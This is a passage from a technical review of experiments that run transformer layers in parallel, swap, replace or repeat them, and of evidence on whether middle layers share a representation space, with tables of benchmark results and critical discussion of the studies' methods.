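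### Speed and accuracy of Layer Parallelism

Calvo González and colleagues measured speed on two A100 GPUs against a baseline of ordinary tensor parallelism on the same GPUs. At the longest text length, Llama 2 7B with a depth of 25 generated a token 1.29 times as fast as the baseline, and Llama 3.2 3B with a depth of 23 was 1.22 times as fast. These gains almost exactly match the reductions in depth, from 32 to 25 (a ratio of 1.28) and from 28 to 23 (1.22). In the final version of the paper, published in 2026, they report a gain of 1.19 times for Llama 2 7B and a 1.5% loss in average benchmark accuracy.

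The table shows how accuracy changed as they ran more pairs in parallel.

| Model | Depth | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 (normal) | 45.8% | 78.2% |
| | 27 | 46.3% | 77.8% |
| | 25 | 45.3% | 76.7% |
| | 24 | 40.8% | 75.8% |
| | 23 | 35.2% | 73.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 (normal) | 56.1% | 75.6% |
| | 24 | 55.1% | 73.8% |
| | 23 | 54.8% | 73.0% |
| | 22 | 46.9% | 71.9% |
| | 20 | 31.1% | 64.1% |

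HellaSwag scores declined gradually as more pairs of layers ran in parallel, but MMLU scores held steady and then fell sharply. In Llama 3.2 3B, adding the sixth pair lowered the MMLU score by eight points and the HellaSwag score by about one. Someone who chose the number of pairs by testing only HellaSwag could easily choose too many.

Calvo González and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B with six pairs of layers running in parallel, training only those layers on general text. After 8,192 steps, MMLU accuracy had risen from 46.9% to 53.0%, recovering about two-thirds of the drop from the original 56.1%. More training did not raise accuracy further.

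They also compared the two models with each other and concluded that a parallelized Llama 2 7B can be both faster and better than an unaltered Llama 3.2 3B. By "better" they mean lower perplexity, which is a poor basis for this comparison because the two models split text into tokens differently. On MMLU, the unaltered 3B model scores about ten points higher than even the unaltered 7B model.

### CQIL

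Zou and colleagues had published a similar method, CQIL, in 2024. It divides a stretch of layers into groups of two or four, gives every layer in a group the same input and sums their contributions. Each layer in a group runs on its own GPU. The table gives their results for the first-generation LLaMA models without fine-tuning. The average score covers ten benchmarks, including MMLU.

| Model | Groups | Depth | Cut in latency | Average score | MMLU |
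|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | none | 32 | – | 65.0 | 35.1 |
| | pairs, layers 13–30 | 23 | 27.0% | 63.2 | 32.9 |
| | fours, layers 15–30 | 20 | 36.0% | 61.5 | 33.2 |
| LLaMA-13B | none | 40 | – | 67.8 | 46.7 |
| | pairs, layers 11–38 | 26 | 34.0% | 65.0 | 40.7 |
| | fours, layers 15–38 | 22 | 43.2% | 65.4 | 43.1 |
| LLaMA-33B | none | 60 | – | 71.7 | 58.2 |
| | pairs, layers 11–58 | 36 | 38.6% | 69.2 | 50.5 |
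| | fours, layers 19–58 | 30 | 48.3% | 69.3 | 52.0 |

In the two larger models, groups of four layers did slightly better than pairs, even though they saved more steps. Zou and colleagues think this is because the groups of four started later in the stack, which left more of the early layers unchanged. The choice of layers can therefore matter more than group size.

CQIL's cuts in latency, the time needed to produce a result, are larger than those from Layer Parallelism, but the figures are not directly comparable. CQIL's percentages are relative to a model that runs its layers one at a time without tensor parallelism, while Calvo González and colleagues compared Layer Parallelism with a baseline that already used both GPUs. In a separate test on LLaMA-13B, Zou and colleagues found that tensor parallelism gave little speedup for small batches of text, while CQIL helped at every batch size.

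CQIL can also pass a layer's attention output to the MLPs of later layers in the same group, which Zou and colleagues call bypassing. Unlike the exchange in Layer Parallelism, bypassing sends information only forward, as in the trained order. In LLaMA-7B with groups of four, full bypassing raised the average score from 60.9 to 61.5 but made the latency reduction one percentage point smaller. Fine-tuning on 500 million tokens almost restored the original performance.

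Neither method reduces the amount of computation. Zou and colleagues note that CQIL therefore saves no electricity, and it leaves the extra GPUs idle while the first and last layers run one at a time.

### Fused MLPs and flattened layers

Bercovich and colleagues at NVIDIA applied the idea to a much larger model. They used Puzzle, an automated search for parts that can be removed from a trained model, to reduce Llama 3.1 405B to 253 billion parameters. This removed attention from many layers and left 50 MLP-only layers in a row.

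Parallel MLPs are especially easy to combine. Each unit inside an MLP adds its own term to the output without using the other units' results, so two MLPs with 1,000 units each that receive the same normalized input are equivalent to one MLP with 2,000 units. Bercovich and colleagues fused 49 of the 50 layers into four wide MLPs this way. Before any retraining, MMLU accuracy fell only from 84.2% to 82.8%, and the score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of ten, fell from 8.83 to 8.35. They then trained the fused model to imitate a stronger one, which raised the scores to 85.2% and 9.10.

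They report that the finished model is 1.71 times as fast as Llama 3.1 405B on eight GPUs. Most of that speedup comes from Puzzle, since the reduced model was already 1.53 times as fast before fusion. Fusion then made it about 12% faster.

In the 49-billion-parameter model, fusing pairs again did less damage than fusing longer groups. Fusing 26 MLPs into 12, mostly in pairs, lowered a combined MMLU and MT-Bench score from 84.7 to 83.9, while fusing them into two lowered it to 81.2. Removing MLPs reduced accuracy more than fusing them did for a similar cut in latency. Fusing the 26 into three cut latency by 10% and accuracy by 3.5%, while removing 20 cut latency by 11% and accuracy by 8.7%.

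Whole layers, which contain both attention and an MLP, were harder to run in parallel. Bercovich and colleagues measured how much each layer's contribution changed direction when they removed another layer, then chose groups of four layers that depended least on one another.

| Groups of four whole layers in parallel | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.7% | 8.87 |
| 1 | 80.5% | 8.67 |
| 2 | 80.0% | 8.67 |
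| 3 | 77.9% | 8.20 |
| 4 | 56.1% | 6.62 |

The first two parallel groups reduced performance only slightly, but the fourth made it collapse, possibly because whole layers change the direction of the residual stream more than MLP-only layers do, so each layer in a group receives an input further from its usual one. The speed gain from running whole layers in parallel was not measured, because the standard high-speed software for running language models did not support it.

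*FlattenGPT* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) combines parallel execution with pruning, so it can also reduce computation. It merges neighbouring layers into one wide layer that sums their attention outputs first and then their MLP outputs, as in Layer Parallelism. It then removes the least useful parts until the wide layer is the size of an ordinary one. To avoid averaging the normalization scales, it multiplies each layer's scale into that layer's own weight matrices, which doesn't change the original model's output. With 20% of the model removed, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5 models kept 90–96% of their benchmark performance.

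*Ladder-residual* (2025) reduces waiting in another way, by changing the residual connections so that GPUs can keep calculating while they exchange results. After light retraining, Llama 3.1 8B matched its original performance and ran 21% faster. Models with 1.2 and 3.5 billion parameters, trained from scratch with this design, performed about as well as standard transformers of the same size and ran over 55% faster.

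## Repeating a layer or putting it in another's place

Apart from the looped parallel groups, the experiments described so far ran each layer at most once. A layer can also run in place of another, or run a second time while all the other layers stay in place. Replacing many middle layers with copies of one layer ruins a model. Repeating a few layers has raised some scores, but the gains depend heavily on how the model was trained and how researchers chose the layers.

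### Filling the middle with copies of one layer

Sun and colleagues overwrote a block of middle layers with copies of the centre layer, which is layer 16 in Llama 2 7B and layer 12 in BERT-Large. As the block grew, scores quickly fell to the level of guessing. This did more damage than any other change they tried, including skipping the whole block, even in BERT-Large, despite its fine-tuning.

The linear approximation explains how running a layer too often can be worse than running nothing. A block of M layers normally adds f_1 + … + f_M to the residual stream, while M copies of the centre layer c add about M f_c. The main errors are

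skipping the block: f_1 + … + f_M
copying the centre layer: M f_c − (f_1 + … + f_M)

Suppose that all the contributions have length 1 and point in unrelated directions. The skip error then has length √M, and the copying error √(M(M − 1)). These are 2.2 and 4.5 for five layers, and 3.3 and 10.5 for 11 layers. The copying error grows faster because the copies all add to the stream in the same direction. If all the layers in the block made the same contribution, the copying error would be zero, so the result supports Sun and colleagues' conclusion that the middle layers perform different functions.

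Sun and colleagues also examined the residual stream in Llama 2 7B when they skipped a block of five layers or replaced it with copies of one of them. When they skipped the block, the similarities between the streams at different depths followed the same pattern as in the full model. When they used copies, the streams drifted away from one another, and their variance was abnormal in the last two layers. They conclude that the repeated layer pushes the stream out of the space that later layers can use. The drift fits the arithmetic above, but it does not show whether the size of the added vector or the loss of the other four layers causes most of the harm. Shrinking each copy's contribution to a fifth would help separate the two, because the copies together would then add only about one normal contribution.

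### Replacing one layer at a time

Garcia replaced single layers and found much smaller effects. Garcia's replacement distance between layers i and j is

R(i, j) = max( KL(i ← j), KL(j ← i) )

where i ← j means that a copy of layer j takes the position of layer i, and KL is the average divergence from the original predictions over a set of prompts. The formula takes the worse of the two directions. Swap distance needs no such rule, since exchanging i with j gives the same model as exchanging j with i.

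Garcia tested all 276 pairs of GPT-2 Medium's 24 layers. The lowest replacement distance was 0.036 nats, for layers 4 and 5 (numbered from 0), and 98 pairs were below 0.10 nats. Nine of the ten closest pairs lay entirely within layers 4 to 8. The distance between layers 0 and 1 was 2.60 nats.

The exact values are uncertain because some of Garcia's figures conflict. For layers 4 and 5, Garcia also lists an average over the two directions of about 0.001 nats. The larger of two positive numbers cannot exceed twice their average, so 0.036 and 0.001 cannot both be right if they describe the same measurements. Garcia also writes that every pair involving layer 23 exceeds 2.0 nats, but that layers 0 and 1 are the only neighbours above 0.10, which would exclude layers 22 and 23. The values are also averages over prompts that varied, and replacement between layers 4 and 5 reached 0.25 nats on one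 prompt.

The collapse that Sun and colleagues found is still compatible with single replacements doing little damage. One replacement introduces only a small error if the two layers make similar contributions, but a long block of copies accumulates many such errors.

The choice of model also matters but probably explains less of the contrast. Llama 3.1 8B, a later relative of Llama 2 7B, also tolerates most single replacements. Of its 31 pairs of neighbouring layers, 27 had a replacement distance below 0.05 nats, and the lowest was 0.005, for layers 11 and 12. Filling the middle of Llama 3.1 8B with copies of one layer would test this explanation directly.

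In Qwen3-8B, by contrast, none of the 32 neighbouring pairs had a replacement distance below 0.10 nats, and the average was 1.13. The direction of the copy mattered a great deal, since counting only the direction that changed the output less for each pair lowers the average to 0.37. Garcia left out another three pairs because replacement in one direction gave no finite KL divergence. Two of them involved layer 6, which was also unusually damaging to skip.

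### Where replacement and swap distance disagree

Garcia used replacement distance, like swap distance, to choose layers for removal. The table compares the results on Wikipedia text, without retraining.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Three layers chosen by swap distance | 24, 25, 26 | 15, 17, 20 |
| Rise in perplexity | 40.3% | 10.2% |
| Three layers chosen by replacement distance | 9, 10, 11 | 28, 31, 32 |
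| Rise in perplexity | 39.1% | 48.1% |
| Rise with five layers chosen by swap distance | 85.0% | 45.4% |
| Rise with five layers chosen by replacement distance | 84.7% | 116.5% |

On Llama 3.1 8B, selecting layers by swap distance and by replacement distance gave two sets with no layers in common, but removing either set did almost the same damage. Swap distance was lower than replacement distance for all 31 pairs of neighbouring layers, and on average it was 30% as large. On Qwen3-8B, the layers selected by replacement distance were late ones, and removing them did nearly five times as much damage as removing those selected by swap distance.

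The results for Pythia 1.4B resemble those for Qwen3-8B. Replacement distance was lowest for layers 9 and 10, near the middle of the stack, while swap distance was lowest late in the stack. Removing three layers raised perplexity by 63% when they were chosen by the swap ranking and by 111% when they were chosen by the replacement ranking. When Garcia repeated the experiment with a stricter evaluation, the increases were 62% and 172%, so the swap ranking still did better, by a wider margin.

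Garcia's reason for choosing layers to prune by swap distance is that a low value means each layer's contribution hardly depends on the other's output. But two layers can give the same result in either order even if they depend on each other, and an independent layer can still make a large contribution, so the support for using swap distance comes from the pruning results. Garcia recommends measuring both distances on the model being pruned before removing any layers.

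### Doubling layers late in the stack

Repeating a layer changes x + f to about x + 2f + J_f f. The error, f + J_f f, is roughly as large as the error from skipping the layer, but in the opposite direction. Repeating a layer should therefore do about as much damage as skipping it, unless adding more of the layer's contribution helps.

Repeating a layer may not help in general, because training could have doubled the layer's contribution by enlarging its output weights, and probably would have if that had lowered the average loss. However, this argument only covers the average over the training text, so a larger contribution might still help on a particular task. Repeating the layer also lets the second run process the output of the first, which enlarging the weights cannot do.

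Sun and colleagues ran layers of Llama 2 7B two or three times to see whether extra processing inside the model could replace generating more text. The altered model performed worse than the original.

In the 2025 version of their paper, Lad and colleagues ran each layer in a block of five twice in a row, so layers 5 to 9 would run as 5-5-6-6-7-7-8-8-9-9. When the block was in the later half of the stack, the predictions consistently had lower entropy than those of the unaltered model. Lad and colleagues link this to neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens, since such neurons become common near the end of the stack. Running them twice would suppress unlikely tokens more strongly.

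Lower entropy means greater confidence, but not necessarily better predictions. Suppose a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Doubling the underlying scores changes these to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.59 nats, but the ranking stays the same. Lad and colleagues also report better benchmark results when the repeated layers lie 80–90% of the way through the model, citing HellaSwag scores for Qwen 2.5 as their example. This suggests that the extra confidence sometimes helps, though one benchmark is limited evidence for a general claim.

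### Repeating a block of middle layers

A model can also run a whole block of layers twice in a row. Repeating layers 8 to 11 gives the order 8-9-10-11-8-9-10-11, so each layer receives its usual predecessor's output except layer 8 in the second run, which receives layer 11's.

Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *From Growing to Looping*, found large gains from this kind of repetition, but in models that start shallow and grow deeper during training. At each stage of growth, copies of middle layers go into the middle of the stack and then train separately from the originals. One method, MIDAS, copies the middle block of four layers, while another, LIDAS, copies the layers at the exact middle. Kapl and colleagues compared models grown by each method with an ordinary model of the same final size.

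One study repeated a block of four middle layers in trained models, some grown by adding layers during training and one trained ordinarily, and tested them on simple reasoning tasks. In one task, the prompt gives a list of words, repeats part of the list, and asks for the next word. Another assigns values such as a=3, b=8 and c=a, then asks for the value of c. On a version of the copying task that used real words, repeating the block raised the grown models' accuracy, in the best case doubling it. Accuracy improved most with the first repetition, was usually highest with two, and often fell with more. The ordinary model rarely benefited.

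Growth is a plausible explanation for this difference. The middle layers of a grown model began as copies of one another, so a block may already be suited to input that resembles its own output. The ordinary model was not grown this way. The doubling was also the best result among the tasks, and some other tasks improved less.

An ordinary model can learn to use a repeated block. Kapl and colleagues ran layers 8 to 11 twice during the last 15% of training, on text with more mathematics than before. Accuracy on GSM8K rose to 12.6% in the ordinary model, compared with 10.6% after the same training without repetition. In LIDAS, it rose from 13.3% to 17.4%. They chose layers 8 to 11 after comparing six blocks on similar tests, so the gains may be slightly overstated.

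Some evidence suggests that repeating layers can also improve an ordinary model without retraining. Ng reported in a 2026 blog post that repeating a block of layers raised accuracy. That report prompted Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, to repeat every contiguous block of Qwen3-8B in turn. They measured accuracy on questions from six subject areas of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten answer options. Repeating layers 18 to 22, numbered from 0, gave the highest accuracy, which was better than the original model's. But accuracy collapsed when they repeated or skipped blocks containing layers from both before and after layer 6. Garcia's skip and replacement tests also suggest that this model is sensitive to changes around that layer.

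The gain is weaker evidence, because Westerhoff and colleagues chose the block by its score on the same questions used to measure the gain. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers and therefore 666 contiguous blocks. If repetition had no effect, and chance typically moved each score by one point, the best of 666 independent results would still show a gain of about three points. Many of the blocks overlap, so their results are not independent and the gain from chance would be smaller. Only a test on new questions could show how much of the gain is real. Westerhoff and colleagues treat the result as preliminary evidence from one model and one benchmark.

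### Searching for a sequence for each question

Ziyue Li, Yang Li and Tianyi Zhou took the idea further in 2026 by searching for a different layer sequence for every question. Each edit to the sequence skips or repeats a block of up to four layers. Their search method, Monte Carlo tree search, runs one sequence, checks whether the answer is correct, and uses the result to decide what to try next. Westerhoff and colleagues reproduced much of this work on six models.

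The search found sequences of blocks that correctly answered many questions the original models had answered incorrectly. Repeating blocks solved more questions than skipping them, and allowing both solved the most. In five of the six models, most of the solved questions had a working sequence shorter than the full model.

However, the search makes many attempts and uses the correct answer, which a real user wouldn't have, to decide which ones worked. Westerhoff and colleagues therefore also used one set of mathematics questions to choose a single altered sequence for each model and difficulty level, then tested it on 500 other questions. The table gives the results for the third of five difficulty levels. Its last column covers all 2,000 questions at that level, including those used to choose the sequence.

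| Model | Trained order | One altered sequence | At least one searched sequence correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 23.0% | 17.9% | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 23.8% | 24.1% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.2% | 37.6% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.6% | 37.1% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.2% | 47.3% | 91.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.0% | 14.3% | 61.7% |

Nearly all of the apparent gain disappears when a single sequence of layers is tested on new questions. Qwen3-32B is the exception, but Westerhoff and colleagues attribute its improvement to the limit of 50 tokens per answer. The altered model reached its answer within that limit more often, so its higher score does not indicate better reasoning.

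Altered sequences did have a modest advantage when both methods had the same number of attempts. Westerhoff and colleagues ranked sequences on one set of questions and ran the top five on another. On average, for 43% of the new questions, at least one of the five gave the right answer, compared with 37% for five randomly sampled answers from the unaltered model. Varying the layers therefore seems useful for producing different attempts, but some method is still needed to identify the correct one.

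Li, Li and Zhou trained a small network, called a router, to pick a sequence of layers from the question alone, and reported that it raised accuracy. Westerhoff and colleagues found no gain when they used a prompt that kept the answers in the right format. With that prompt, the router's first choice was the trained order for every model, difficulty level and search run. Under the original conditions, the router improved some results, but only where the prompt had led the model to format its answers badly, and a single fixed sequence repaired the format better. Format repair does not explain the gains reported for Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which had no formatting problem, but Westerhoff and colleagues could not reproduce those gains.

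Another test casts doubt on gains in multiple-choice accuracy. Westerhoff and colleagues took layer sequences that had corrected Qwen3-8B's wrong answers on MMLU-Pro, then moved the answer options to different letters. The model now did worse with these sequences than with its trained order, whose accuracy hardly changed. Many of the corrections had evidently come from a preference for a particular letter. The test covered sequences found for individual questions, not the repeated block of layers 18 to 22, but the gain from that block was measured on the same model and benchmark and needs the same check.

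The corrections were also fragile. When a sequence of two or more edits fixed a wrong answer, undoing a single edit brought the error back in 45–67% of cases, depending on the model. Wrong answers close to the correct one were about 1.5 times as likely to be fixed as unrelated ones. Westerhoff and colleagues infer that most successful sequences slightly adjust an answer the model had nearly reached, rather than giving it a new way to reason.

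### Swapping layers in looped models

A model can work well with repeated layers if it runs them that way throughout training. Kapl and colleagues trained a fully looped model, which runs four layers in order six times. They also trained a model that loops only in the middle, with four separate layers at the start, four that run four times, and four separate layers at the end. Both take 24 steps, like the ordinary 24-layer model. On new text, the fully looped model had a loss of 2.12 nats and the partly looped model 2.05, compared with 1.96 for the ordinary model. The collapse that Sun and colleagues saw when they filled Llama 2 7B with copies therefore reflects how that model was trained, not a general limit on reusing layers.

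Kapl and colleagues then swapped layers in the middle of these models and tested them on LAMBADA and the variable-assignment task. The fully looped model lost much more accuracy than the ordinary one, while the model with separate first and last layers lost about as much as the ordinary model and LIDAS. Swapping blocks of two layers gave the same pattern. Looping therefore does not by itself make a model more sensitive to layer order.

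Normalization cannot easily explain the difference. The residual stream grows more slowly in the fully looped model than in the ordinary one, which should let each layer's contribution affect the next layer more. But the stream also grows slowly in LIDAS and in the model that loops only in the middle, and both tolerate swaps well.

Kapl and colleagues think the separate outer layers explain the difference. In the fully looped model, the same four layers must process the embeddings, do the work of the middle layers and prepare the output. But that model also has only a third as many distinct layers as the one that loops in the middle, which could make each layer harder to move. Another model they trained could help separate these explanations. It runs 12 layers twice, so it has as many distinct layers as the model that loops in the middle but no separate outer layers. If swaps damaged it as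 badly as they damaged the fully looped model, the lack of separate outer layers would be the more likely cause.

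## Whether the middle layers share a representation space

A trained model often keeps working, without retraining, when a middle layer receives its input from a layer other than the one that normally precedes it. Sun and colleagues attribute this to a shared representation space, meaning that the middle layers read and write information in the same format. Suppose that after layer 10, one direction in the residual stream marks a word as plural. If the format is shared, the same direction also marks plurals after layer 20, so a layer that detects plurals can work in either position. Sun and colleagues suspect that residual connections lead to this shared format during training. Nothing encourages a shared format in a network without these connections.

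### Three claims that need different evidence

The hypothesis is easy to confuse with two other claims, that the middle layers receive similar vectors and that they compute the same function.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| The layers receive similar vectors | Cosine similarity and CKA between layers |
| The layers can use one another's outputs | Skipping, swapping, shuffling, running in parallel |
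| The layers compute the same function | Replacing a layer with a copy of another |

Llama 2 7B's performance collapsed when copies of one layer replaced its middle layers. This is evidence against the middle layers all computing the same function, but layers can share a representation space and still perform different operations in it.

The best evidence that layers can use one another's outputs is that Llama 2 7B did better with its middle layers reordered than removed. A layer that could not use an unfamiliar input would add something meaningless to the stream, and the model would do better without it. The reordered layers must therefore have added something useful.

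Even so, reordering doesn't show that the middle layers use one another's outputs. Every middle layer also receives the early layers' contributions, which don't change when only the middle layers are reordered. The middle layers might all rely on those contributions and make little use of one another's.

### Cosine similarity and CKA

Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two vectors. For (1, 0) and (1, 1) it is 0.71, and doubling either vector does not change it. To compare two layers, researchers take the residual stream for the same token after each layer, compute the cosine, and average over many tokens.

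Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two layers arrange a whole set of tokens. Let X and Y hold the vectors from the two layers, with one row per token, and subtract the average from each column. The linear version is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖ )

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. It is high when tokens that are close together in one layer are also close together in the other.

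The two measures can disagree completely, as these invented examples with four tokens show.

| | Layer A | Layer B | Average cosine | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) | (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1), (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| One large coordinate | (10, 1), (10, 1), (10, −1), (10, −1) | (10, 1), (10, −1), (10, 1), (10, −1) | 0.99 | 0 |

A high CKA does not show that two layers use the same format. In the first example, layer B rotates every vector by 90 degrees. The tokens keep the same arrangement, so CKA is 1, but a later layer that reads the first coordinate would get the wrong number for every token. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) note in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* that CKA ignores such rotations and uniform changes of scale. CKA also provides no way to convert one layer's vectors into the other's (*Learning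 Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, 2026).

In the second example, the first coordinate is always 10, so it carries no information about the token. The second coordinate separates the tokens differently in each layer. Cosine similarity is still close to 1 because the large first coordinate dominates it. The same problem can arise in trained transformers, whose representations often have a few coordinates that are far larger than the rest. CKA removes constant values by subtracting the averages, but a large coordinate that varies between tokens can dominate it too.

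### Similarity blocks in language models

Sun and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between all pairs of layers in Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and BERT-Large. The middle layers' vectors formed one large block of high similarity, which included even the fourth layer from the start and the fourth from the end. In the 40-layer Llama 2 13B, the layers fell into groups of layer 0, layers 1 to 3, the middle layers, and the last one or two layers. Sun and colleagues took this to suggest that the model has three representation spaces, for its beginning, middle and end.

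They found the same three groups in Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, using 100 text samples from LAMBADA. The ending group was a single layer in every Pythia model. They conclude that the beginning and middle groups grow in proportion to the number of layers. But they also report that the beginning group makes up a smaller share of larger models, so its growth cannot be strictly proportional.

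Lad and colleagues used CKA and found blocks of layers in GPT-2 XL, Pythia 2.8B and other models. They infer that neighbouring layers within a block perform a similar kind of computation. CKA alone cannot support that inference, because it compares the contents of the residual stream and not what each layer does to them. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (Liu, Hsiung and colleagues, 2025) uses CKA to look for boundaries instead, identifying "critical layers" from changes in the representations.

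### Why high similarity is weak evidence

Neighbouring layers have similar outputs partly because each layer only adds to what is already in the stream. Suppose the stream is (10, 0) and the next layer adds (0, 3). The result, (10, 3), has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, but a layer that reads only the second coordinate would receive 0 before the addition and 3 after it. If ten layers each added a vector of length 3 in a new orthogonal direction, the first and last streams would still have a cosine similarity of 0.73.

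The same arithmetic can produce blocks in a plot of similarities between layers. Suppose one layer adds a perpendicular vector of length 20 to a stream of length 10. The streams before and after that layer have a cosine similarity of 0.45. If each of the next ten layers adds a vector of length 3 in a new direction, all the streams after the large addition have cosine similarities of at least 0.92 with one another. The plot would show a sharp boundary at the large addition, followed by a nearly uniform block, even though every layer in the block added a vector in a new direction.

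Other measures change considerably through the middle of the stack. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) measured how widely a text's token vectors spread out at each layer. In models trained to predict the next token, such as Pythia, the vectors became much more compressed around the middle layers, while the spread changed less in BERT. The layers could still share a format, because they can write different content in the same format. But the result shows that large changes in the stream can occur within a block of high cosine similarity.

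### Comparing the blocks with skips and swaps

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that high similarity only suggests a shared space. They put more weight on the finding that, in Llama 2 7B, the layers that form the middle block are also the ones that can be skipped or swapped with little damage.

Westerhoff and colleagues found a similar match in Qwen3-8B with a different measure of similarity. They used a symmetric version of KL divergence to compare the next-token probabilities obtained from each layer's output. Similarity changed sharply at layer 6, and accuracy collapsed when a skipped or repeated block crossed that boundary. The layers after a second boundary, at layer 25, were similar to one another, and the model tolerated skipping them. Westerhoff and colleagues call the match correlational.

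The size of each layer's contribution could also explain both the blocks and the tolerance, more simply than a shared format does. Layers that add little to the stream leave it similar from one layer to the next, and skipping or swapping them changes little. A layer that adds a lot creates a boundary between blocks, and skipping it removes a large part of the stream. To rule out this explanation, one could compare swaps within a block with swaps across a boundary, using layers with equally large contributions.

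The match is also imperfect. The last layer forms its own group in every Pythia model, but Belrose and colleagues found that removing the last layer of Pythia 6.9B did little harm. Using cosine similarity to choose which layers to remove has sometimes worked badly, as in Garcia's test on Llama 3.1 8B.

### A format that changes slowly with depth

The middle layers might instead use a format that drifts from layer to layer, so that a layer can read the output of its neighbours but not that of distant layers. Suppose the directions that carry information turn by 10 degrees per layer. A layer that reads the stream one position too early would still pick up 98% of a signal, since the cosine of 10 degrees is 0.98. A layer that reads it nine positions too early would pick up nothing, because the directions would be perpendicular. Skipping one layer or swapping two neighbours can't distinguish this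 drift from a fixed format, so tests over longer distances are needed.

Calvo González and colleagues' experiments on Llama 2 7B are evidence against drift that fast. When they ran ten layers in parallel, the last layer read the stream as it was nine layers earlier than usual, but the model still worked and did better than with layers removed. A drift of 2 degrees per layer would fit these results, because the last layer would still pick up 95% of the signal after nine layers of drift.

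Swapping distant layers in BERT generally did more damage than swapping close ones. Drift could also explain this, but so could the fact that a distant swap puts more pairs of layers out of order.

The stream clearly grows with depth. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) describes a tool that applies one set of weights to the streams of all layers, and because of this growth the tool works only after normalizing their lengths. Normalization also lets a transformer layer read a longer or shorter stream than usual, but the layer's contribution may be the wrong size for a new position. If a late layer writes large contributions to suit a long stream, they could be too large relative to the rest of the stream when the layer is moved earlier.

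Several methods fit a map from one layer's vectors to another's. The tuned lens learns an affine map, which is a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector, so that the model's output step can be applied to the stream from an earlier layer. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two other methods, Jump to Conclusions and Patchscopes, as following the same principle. An improvement from such a map could come from converting between formats or from estimating what the layers in between would have added, so it doesn't by itself show that the format has changed.

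Nonlinear changes between layers are equally ambiguous evidence. *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear and Does Not Descend* (2026) reports that a quadratic map predicted the layer-to-layer change in token representations better than a linear map did at every layer of Pythia 160M and 410M. The analysis reduced each vector to 16 components. Attention and the MLP are nonlinear, so one would expect this result even if every layer wrote in the same format.

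### Following features through the layers

A sparse autoencoder allows a more direct test. It describes each vector as a combination of a few directions from a long learned list, and researchers try to interpret each direction as a feature, such as a topic or a grammatical property. They usually train a separate autoencoder for each layer. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) presents a single autoencoder trained on all layers, so each feature has the same direction in every layer.

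For a given token, a feature was often active at only one layer, but that layer could differ from token to token. The researchers had expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on, because the residual stream is supposed to preserve information. Features were active at more layers in larger models.

These results give some support to a shared format. If each depth needed its own directions, a feature would tend to appear at the same depth for every token. The features' brief activity is harder to explain if the stream simply stores them unchanged. Drift in the format could cause this, but the findings stayed qualitatively similar after the researchers used tuned-lens maps to correct for differences between layers, so the cause is probably not a format change that those maps can undo.

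Crosscoders can follow a feature even if its direction changes between layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that they use one list of features for several layers but give each feature a separate output direction at every layer. Finding features that span many layers would therefore not by itself show that the layers share a format, but comparing a feature's directions at different layers would show how much they differ.

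Kaneko and colleagues also let the directions vary. They trained separate sparse features for each layer to predict the features of the next one, and tested the method on eight models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Gemma and Llama families. Features in neighbouring layers corresponded more closely than with the comparison methods, one of which used the same encoder for all layers. This is weak evidence against a common format, because they trained their own features to correspond. They acknowledge that the measure overlaps with the training goal and rely mainly on other tests to judge the method.

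### Concept directions that turn with depth

Linear probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a property along one direction of the stream, can also test whether the format stays the same. Lad and colleagues trained a separate probe at every layer to judge whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then declined. Because each layer had its own probe, the result shows where the information is easy to read but not whether its direction stays the same across layers.

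*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) compared concept directions in 29 models. For each of 17 concepts, such as formality and credibility, Henry used pairs of sentences in which one expressed the concept and the other did not. The concept's direction at a layer is the difference between the average vectors of the two groups of sentences. For each concept, Henry then divided the model into segments around the layers where the two groups were easiest to tell apart, which gave about two segments on average.

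Between the start and end of a segment, the concept's direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.285. Sampling noise alone would have lowered it to about 0.970. From the last layer of a segment to the next layer, the average similarity was 0.828, excluding segments that ended at the model's final layer. If every step had that similarity and turned in a new direction, the cosine would fall to 0.285 after about seven layers. The segments cover the whole model, so some of the turning may come from the first and last layers.

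A cosine similarity of 0.828 corresponds to a turn of 34 degrees, far more than the 10 degrees per layer that already seemed too fast for Llama 2 7B. This doesn't necessarily mean that the representation drifts rapidly, because a concept's main direction can turn without the old one disappearing. Suppose an early layer represents formality with a vector of length 1, and later layers add a perpendicular vector of length 3. The main directions before and after the addition have a cosine similarity of 0.32, close to Henry's average, yet the original vector is still in the stream at full length. A layer that reads the old direction could still pick up the original vector, though normalization would weaken the signal.

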